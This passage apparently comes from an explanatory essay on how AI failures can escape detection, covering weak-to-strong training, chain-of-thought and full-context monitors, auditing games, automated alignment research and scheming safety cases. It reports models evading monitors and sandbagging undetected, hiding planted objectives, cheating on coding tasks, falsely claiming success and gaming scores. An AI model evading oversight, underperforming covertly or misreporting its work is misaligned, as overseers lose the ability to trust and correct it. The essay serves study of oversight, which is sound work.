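$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

The three terms are accuracies, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

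"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports an experiment in which GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a training rule that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, strong models trained on weak labels recovered much less of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct labels.

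Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the results of such experiments may be too encouraging. The strong model's general training may have included human answers to similar questions, which won't help with questions that no human can answer. And because future models' training data contains many examples of human judgment, they may imitate human errors more easily than today's models imitate the errors of a small network.

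Anthropic reported much higher figures in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), where copies of Claude searched for better ways to train one small model on another's labels. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap, while Anthropic's researchers had reached 23% after a week of work on existing methods. On new tasks, the best method recovered 94% in mathematics but only 47% in coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a much larger production model.

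Even a student that recovers 97% of the gap could miss the failure that the payments company fears. Suppose the teacher labels 8,000 of 10,000 changes correctly and the ceiling is all 10,000. The student would then label 9,940 correctly, and its 60 errors could include every change with a predictable key. The company also couldn't calculate the percentage recovered for its own problem, because the formula needs correct labels.

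### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. This is most useful when the finished work doesn't contain evidence of the failure. If the payments model wrote that it was choosing a secret and calculating the fixed number from it, a monitor could stop the change even though nobody could recover the secret from the code. Monitors also work while the model is in use, so they can catch failures that never arose in testing.

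Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on the model having to write down a harmful plan, in readable form, to carry it out. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper describing this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over its chain of thought and puts less information in it that could incriminate it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tests.

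OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes results from a test of how well models can control their reasoning when told to. On chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests but couldn't complete the ones in which Astra acts as an agent.

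How worrying this is depends partly on what else the monitor can see. OpenAI tested monitors that read only the model's reasoning, monitors that see only its actions, and full-context monitors, which see both. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak says that full-context monitors, which the company uses in practice, "still work reliably". But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability" for Astra than for Sol across most output lengths. Both statements can be true, since a detection rate may fall and still be high. But the trend is bad, and OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence in these monitors soon if later models decline at a similar rate.

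*Astra is hard to monitor* also disputes OpenAI's suggestion that evasion is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because written reasoning can help with a harmful task even if no line of it looks harmful. The objection is sound, since a model might need only some ordinary-looking arithmetic to plan a predictable key.

OpenAI attributes the decline to greater general ability, and denies that the model's design or training pressure on its reasoning was responsible. According to the commentary, the decline is too large for that explanation alone. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's looped design, which lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI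 researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failure in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. The payments company likewise shouldn't treat a lack of alerts from its monitor as proof that the system being monitored is reliable in other settings.

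### When one transcript can't settle the matter

A monitor can also fail because the record it reads lacks the information needed to detect a problem. Xu studied an assistant that serves several customers at once. When a customer asks for their delivery address, the assistant gives one. If the address belongs to a different customer, the assistant has leaked private data, but the conversation looks the same as it would if the address were correct.

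Xu scored monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they block and the share of clean conversations they approve, so guessing scores 50%. Let P₀ and P₁ be the probabilities of different conversations when the assistant is clean and when it leaks, and let A be the set of conversations that a monitor approves. Its balanced accuracy is then

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[P_0(A)-P_1(A)\big]\;\le\;\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

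TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to any set of conversations. The best possible monitor can only guess when TV is 0 and can be perfectly accurate when TV is 1. TV therefore turns the yes-or-no indistinguishability argument into a scale. The gap between a monitor's score and the limit reflects the evidence that was available to the monitor but that it didn't use.

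Xu could set TV to any level by choosing what leaked, from a wrong address that looked as plausible as the right one (TV of 0) to a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address (TV of 1). The nine language models used as monitors all scored about 50% at 0, as they had to. They averaged only 60.9% at 1, although a 20-line program that checked whether the value was of the right kind scored 100%. Telling the models to make that check raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8% among the seven that Xu tested with and without this instruction.

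So the models often failed to look for something they could recognise. When a single conversation held no evidence, Xu tried giving the models more conversations.

| What the monitor had | Score without a comparison rule | Score with a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 50.5% | 50.4%, comparing it with an imagined second run |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true record (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

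For the second run, Xu repeated the request and changed only the other customer's data. If the answer changed too, it must have depended on that data. Asking a model to imagine this run didn't help, because its imagined result matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Usually it repeated the value it had already seen. When a model was given the option to say that it couldn't verify the answer, which was the right response, it did so only 12.6% of the time.

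A real second run can also miss failures, because somebody must decide what to compare. In one test, the assistant sometimes leaked a detail by mentioning it in passing. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 1.4% of those leaks. Monitors told to block a conversation if anything differed caught 90.4%, but they also blocked 75.7% of clean conversations, because the assistant's wording varies from run to run.

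Xu found no clear link between a model's general ability and its score, but only a strong link would show up in a sample of nine models. The models are also old, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may well notice a blood group in the wrong place without a hint. Most of the conversations were artificial, and the monitors weren't reading chains of thought. The bound doesn't depend on any of this and holds for every monitor that sees a single record.

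Running the model a second time would not help the payments company detect predictable keys, because an honest model and a dishonest one would both return a new random-looking number each time. The evidence that distinguishes them may exist only inside the model.

### Auditing a model's internals

Auditors can use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, to look for signs of a hidden goal or hidden knowledge. They usually combine it with long conversations with the model and searches of its training data. Audits are meant to find evidence that the model's work doesn't show, and they may also reveal a tendency that testing never triggered. They depend on the auditor's tools picking up the relevant signal and on the auditor understanding what it means.

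Researchers measure this with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models used to train AIs, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong but not what. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

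Later in 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent found the planted objective 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it 42% of the time. Suppose the payments company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden goal. Suppose also that the pooled audit would find such a goal 42% of the time and never raise a false alarm. An audit that found nothing would then lower that chance only from 10% to about 6%.

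*AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to disclose it. Tools that worked well on their own often didn't help an auditing agent that had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results. The agent did best with tools that only questioned the model in varied ways, and tools that examined the model's internals helped less. Success also varied greatly with how the developers had planted the behaviour, so, as with Wen and colleagues' probe, a detection rate for one kind of flaw may not hold for others.

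*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder contest, over models that deliberately underperformed. The auditors couldn't reliably tell these models from honest ones, even with access to their internals. But when they briefly trained the underperforming models on correct demonstrations, the models showed their full ability. So the auditors could remove the failure without detecting it. This works for underperformance because somebody can supply a correct demonstration. The engineers could demonstrate a sound key generator too, but they couldn't tell whether training on it had stopped the model from planting secrets elsewhere.

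### Handing the research to AIs

If none of these methods is good enough, AIs might invent better ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a plan of this kind. Copies of Agent N work with people on how to align Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, Agent N+1 helps assess Agent N+2.

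This could in principle help with every cause of missed failures, since AI researchers might produce a better test, a better judge or a better way to look inside models. It assumes that people can tell sound research from research that only looks sound.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if no agent is scheming to sabotage the work.

1. Some research tasks are crisp, such as proving a theorem, because experts can agree on whether the result is right. Others are fuzzy and have no clear standard of success.
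2. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus. On others their judgment is systematically wrong.
3. A safety assessment depends on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. Nobody can safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so researchers must decide what indirect tests reveal about it. They must then combine many uncertain results.
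4. Agents that learn from human approval will therefore make mistakes on these tasks that people don't notice.
5. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here the company may learn of one only after it has deployed a misaligned model.

Human researchers make undetected mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot, partly because of the selection effect, in which training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, produce more papers than anyone can read carefully, and rely on arguments that people can't follow.

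Combining the evidence can fail even when every paper is correct, because results from agents with the same weights and training may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is scheming, and then receives ten reassuring papers. An honest model would always produce a reassuring result, and a scheming one would do so half the time. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption that makes their results reassuring whether or not the model is scheming, the probability falls only to about 4.8%, and ninety more papers with the same assumption would not noticeably lower it.

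Current models already produce misleading work, especially on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. People can catch most such errors today. The argument is about what happens when they can't, and there is little direct evidence about that yet.

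Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong generalisation is the best evidence on the other side. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, working about 800 hours in total at a cost of roughly $18,000. They far outperformed the human baseline on a real research problem, but some also gamed the score. In a mathematics task, for example, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, bypassing the weak teacher. Anthropic's researchers recognised and discounted these tricks.

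This is impressive, but it doesn't test Bowkis and colleagues' main claim, because a computer could score the problem from known answers, which made it a crisp task or close to one. They accept that agents can do such work early on, while people choose the targets. They worry about a later stage when agents also invent the measures of success, because a flaw in one measure would spread to all the research that relied on it.

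Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful about automation. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), he argued that instead of solving the whole problem themselves, people need an AI that is aligned enough, and good enough at alignment research, to do better than they can. He expected checking its work to be easier than doing it. In January 2026 he wrote that alignment wasn't solved but increasingly looked solvable. His case is strong where a result can be reproduced or a proof checked, but much weaker for the final judgment the company would act on, that the evidence as a whole shows a model is safe.

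Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for such judgments, neither of them ready. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over, but they would have to judge the hard tasks to check. Or they could use scalable oversight to break a hard judgment into easier ones, but existing schemes, including debate, have no good way to combine the easier judgments when their uncertainties are linked. In the meantime, Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments, such as having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and counting how many the reviewers find.

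### A safety case that assumed its overseers

A developer's safety case combines such judgments, and outsiders can examine how much of it depends on oversight that nobody has measured. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming because that would require both basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked both.

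Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They found that the need for stealth rests on the claim that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. DeepMind's diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found neither in DeepMind's paper. They concluded that oversight was "assumed, not evidenced".

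They offered two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Because these were accidents, they don't show how often deliberate sabotage would succeed. But they do show that a single change could be enough for a saboteur, because one change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage.

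The comparison with employees has other weaknesses, several of which DeepMind listed itself. An AI can work faster than its reviewers, produce more code than they can read, and write code they don't understand. Many copies may fail in the same way at once. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. DeepMind still judged that its case would hold in the near future, but it gave no figures for the remaining risks and didn't explain why they were acceptable.

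The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and said that the argument's gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. Their standard is right for a case that a company means to act on, but harsh for one meant only as research.

Some of the same people later tried to build a case without the assumption. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues imagine a robotics company that wants a Gemini model to write code for robots that work beside people. They first adopt DeepMind's premise about human oversight, then withdraw it because it "lacks any quantification" and no measurement could support or undermine it.

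They replaced it with a number, E, the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the company's checks stop before the code goes live. The planted changes come from an imagined adversary that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and can spread an attack over many changes. The checks cover every change, run on systems that the AI can't alter, and examine its changes together as well as one by one. Like any rate measured on planted flaws, E may not hold for other kinds of flaws, and Barrett and colleagues say that none of the evidence for it has been gathered yet.

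Their case therefore has another layer that doesn't depend on E. The robots would have physical limits that no software can override, so some harmful code could pass every check and still be unable to hurt anyone.
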